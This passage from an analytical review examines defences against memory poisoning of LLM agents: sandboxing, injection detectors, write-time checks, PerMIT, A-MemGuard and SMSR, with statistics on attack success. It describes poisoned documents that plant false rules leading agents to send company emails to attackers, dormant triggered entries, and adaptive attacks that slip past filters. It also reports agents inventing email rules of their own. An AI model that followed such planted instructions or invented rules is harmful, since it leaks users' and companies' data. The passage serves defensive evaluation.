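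The sixth defence, Memory Sandbox, takes away the tool for reading stored entries in the final session. It reduced the attack's average success rate to 11.1%, with a rate of 0% on eight models and 100% on the ninth, QwQ-32B. Without a defence, QwQ-32B had been the only model to resist the attack, drafting the email to the attacker but declining to send it. When it could no longer read its memory, it went back to the original document and followed the false rule. Leong suggests that the model treats its own notes as advice but company documents as orders. QwQ-32B's resistance without a defence was also fragile, since it had carried out the attack every time in an earlier test with a longer context window.

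Leong reports that Memory Sandbox does not reduce the agents' usefulness, because they completed the harmless task in every run. But the agents could not read any stored values, so the task can't have needed them. An invoice agent under the same restriction could see an entry named "Harlow account" but could not read the account number. Two of the models invented harmless rules about where to send email when the tool was missing. An agent that invented an account number in the same way could lose the company's money even without an attacker.

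### Filters and the kinds of poison they miss

In their benchmark MPBench, Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing detectors for prompt injection also recognise memory poisoning.

| Detector | Poisoned inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks with visible signs | Attacks that look ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
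| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |

The last two columns separate poisoned inputs with visible signs of an attack, such as an explicit command to save something, from those that look like ordinary facts or records. PromptArmor, using a 70-billion-parameter model, did best but still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as poisoned ones.

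Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because retraining or adapting three of the detectors helped little overall. But results for individual detectors were more mixed. Retraining raised PIGuard's detection of ordinary-looking attacks from 18% to 47%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%. CommandSans's false alarm rate fell from 45% to 9%, and it caught more attacks. These gains may partly reflect features of the benchmark, but they show that the original scores could be improved. The earlier point about identical emails is a better argument for a structural limit, because no amount of training can enable a detector to tell them apart.

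Even when a defence misses a poisoned input, the attack may fail because the agent may not store the input or act on it. Gao and colleagues measured the agent's final response instead of counting missed inputs. They tested twelve defences on their three levels of poison: directly harmful entries (level 1), entries that are harmful in combination (level 2) and entries that wait for a particular situation (level 3). The table shows the average share of cases in which the attacker got the intended response, and accuracy on the same tasks without poison.

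| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94% |
| Consistency check before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 94% |
| Model judge before writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 94% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94% |
| Several checks combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 94% |

The consistency check reduced the attacker's success by 89% at level 1, but by only 56% at level 2 and 64% at level 3. These figures support Gao and colleagues' argument that checks at the write stage are weaker when the harm appears later. The model judge's results fit that argument less well. It reduced success by 73%, 57% and 75% at the three levels, so it did as well against dormant entries (level 3) as against direct ones (level 1). A likely reason is that a dormant instruction can look suspicious before anything triggers it. For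 example, an instruction to copy every year-end report to an outside address looks suspicious months before the year ends. Both checks did relatively poorly at level 2 because each entry may look innocent on its own. Preferring reliable sources at retrieval worked much better there, because the attack fails if even one of its pieces isn't retrieved.

The 94% accuracy in the last column doesn't show whether the defence accepts genuine updates, because in the runs without poison the agent receives no new entry before it answers the question. A check that refused every change to a stored fact would lose no accuracy in these runs, even though it would reject Harlow Paper's genuine change of bank.

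### When the model itself resists

In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark tests of PerMIT, some models resisted the attack even without a defence, which makes it hard to judge how much a defence helps. They compared PerMIT with several other defences, including their own version of *A-MemGuard*, which compares the lines of reasoning that related memories lead to, treats disagreement as a sign of poisoning, and keeps a separate store of lessons from past failures. Another defence, the auditor, uses a language model to check each retrieved record. The table gives attack success rates for vector search unless it names another memory design.

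| Configuration | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, list of saved notes | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| No defence, Mem0 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| No defence, vector search | 0% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| No defence, recent history | 0% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| A-MemGuard | 0% | 15% | 70% | 25% |
| Auditor | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
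| PerMIT, a model decides | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Claude column can't separate a good defence from a useless one, because a defence that did nothing would also score 0%. The results for Kimi with vector search are far more informative, since 80% of attacks succeeded there without a defence. The auditor stopped all of them and A-MemGuard stopped few. The auditor is a simple check by a language model and has no proof, yet only one attack in 80 got past it overall, so the table provides no evidence that PerMIT's theorems made PerMIT safer than the auditor.

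The PerMIT rows also come from a different kind of test. Jiang and colleagues put the poison directly into untrusted memory. Besides running the agent, their test program tried to pass whatever the reader found to the email tool. This tests the gate well because the attack doesn't depend on the agent itself sending anything, but it makes a direct comparison with the 80% for undefended Kimi doubtful.

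Even with a gate that accepted everything, attacks succeeded in at most 10% of cases. The reader often returned a clean value or refused to follow the poisoned memory, so in those cases nothing harmful reached the gate. GLM-5 and Kimi each had a 10% rate over 20 cases, so about four harmful values got through in total. If the same four reached the gate when a model was deciding what to accept, its perfect score is based on only four decisions. A model that decided by coin toss would also have stopped all four about 6% of the time.

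None of this weakens PerMIT's theorems, which hold even if the model does whatever the attacker wants. The tests help check whether the software meets the theorems' assumptions, but they reveal little about that when the model resists the attack. For example, the "provable" taint policy failed with GLM-5 but not with Claude, although the faulty code was the same. A stronger test would replace the agent with a program that always attempts the forbidden action, so that a model's resistance couldn't hide a fault in the software. Any unapproved value that reached the tool would reveal such a fault.

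The versions of PerMIT differ more in utility than in attack success. With a gate that always decided correctly, the harmonic mean was between 86% and 96% across the four models. When each model judged its own requests, it was between 79% and 90%, and the model wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of harmless values. Smaller models did worse. When one of them judged Kimi's requests, Kimi's harmonic mean fell from 90% to 50%, because the small model rejected about a third of harmless values. Each harmless task required about one decision on average, so a company that had the clerk decide instead should expect frequent questions.

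### What zero successes can show

If an attack has success probability p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 trials, p = 1 − 0.861, or 13.9%. For 100 trials it is 3.0%, and for larger n it is close to 3/n. Leong uses the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious. Its upper end for zero successes is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which gives 16.1% for 20 trials and 3.7% for 100. By the first formula, it takes 299 failed attacks in a row to show that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time.

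In a separate test by Leong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never stored the false rule in 100 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have about an 85% chance of planting at least one entry.

The formula requires independent trials, but many benchmark runs are nearly identical. Leong turned off random sampling and used the same malicious document and final request throughout, so the 40 runs of a given model and defence nearly always ended the same way. The interval of 8.3% to 14.8% around Memory Sandbox's average treats 40 runs on each of nine models as 360 separate trials, when they are closer to nine. Jiang and colleagues tested three more models, and PerMIT's rate was again zero whenever a model made the decisions. Pooling all seven sets of 20 cases would put the upper limit at about 2%, but the trials aren't independent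 because every set uses the same 20 cases.

A zero can also come from a mistake in the test. While building the experiment, Leong found that one model stopped before sending the email because the drafting tool had replied "Task complete". The result looked exactly like a refusal until Leong changed the message.

### Why fixed attacks understate the danger

Even an accurate attack success rate applies only to the attacks in the test. Suppose an attacker could use 100 different emails and a defence stops 99 of them. A test that tries each email once measures a 1% attack success rate. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the product will find the one that gets through and succeed every time.

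*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Its attackers used automated search and beat one defence in every case on a standard benchmark. It concludes that a defence tested only against a fixed set of attacks should not be considered robust. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), one earlier study got past 12 defences with adaptive attacks and another got past all eight that it tested. The same reasoning applies to defences against memory poisoning, although these studies are not about memory.

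Das and colleagues' tests of an 80-character limit show how a fixed set of attacks can make a defence against memory poisoning look stronger than it is. In a few samples they examined, successful malicious emails averaged more than five times that length, so a fixed set of such emails would have made the limit look strong. When the search for attacks could adapt, the limit made no difference on Gemini with a list of saved notes, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time.

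The results from Leong, MPBench and Gao and colleagues come from fixed attacks, so they are best read as minimum success rates for attackers. The web agent benchmark's adaptive test is also limited, because it allows the attacker only ten rounds of queries to the defended agent, and a defence that survives those may still fail against an attacker who has a thousand.

### A measured 3.8% or a proved 10.4%

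Sharma compared SMSR, which takes a vote over random samples of memory, with a simplified version of A-MemGuard. Sharma tested each defence in 450 trials with one poisoned entry and 20 legitimate ones. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against A-MemGuard and 8.0% against SMSR, below SMSR's proved bound of 10.4%.

Sharma calls the two comparable because their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (2.4% to 6.0% and 5.8% to 10.9%). But intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is clear. The difference here is 4.2 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 7 points if the trials are independent, so A-MemGuard probably did better on these 15 scenarios.

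Sharma's version produces one answer using memory and one without, and returns the second if the two disagree. The scenarios concern the policies of an invented company, which no model could know without memory, so the two answers disagreed whenever memory supplied the false policy. They would probably disagree about a genuine policy too. Sharma gives no utility figure for this version, and part of its low attack success rate may come from ignoring memory. Jiang and colleagues' version kept most of its usefulness on several models but let through 70% of attacks on Kimi. The original paper reports cutting attack success by more than 95% with little loss of usefulness. The defence's results thus vary considerably with the implementation and the attacks.

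SMSR makes ten model calls for each question instead of one, although running them in parallel limits the delay. Correct answers fell from 90% to 85%, which is probably a difference of just one question out of 20, if Sharma divided the 80 utility trials evenly among the four configurations.

The choice between A-MemGuard and SMSR depends on the attacker a company expects. A-MemGuard's measured rate of 3.8% is only a minimum for its worst case, which could be far higher. SMSR's 10.4% is a maximum that holds for any wording, provided that only one of the 20 retrieved entries is poisoned and the software counts the votes correctly. A company that mainly faces copied attacks could reasonably prefer A-MemGuard's lower measured rate, if the agent can still use its memory, but a company whose attackers will study its defence has more reason to want SMSR's certified maximum.

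That advantage shrinks quickly as the attacker plants more entries. With three poisoned entries among 13, the bound is 94.5%, which is higher than the 93.3% success rate Sharma measured with no defence.
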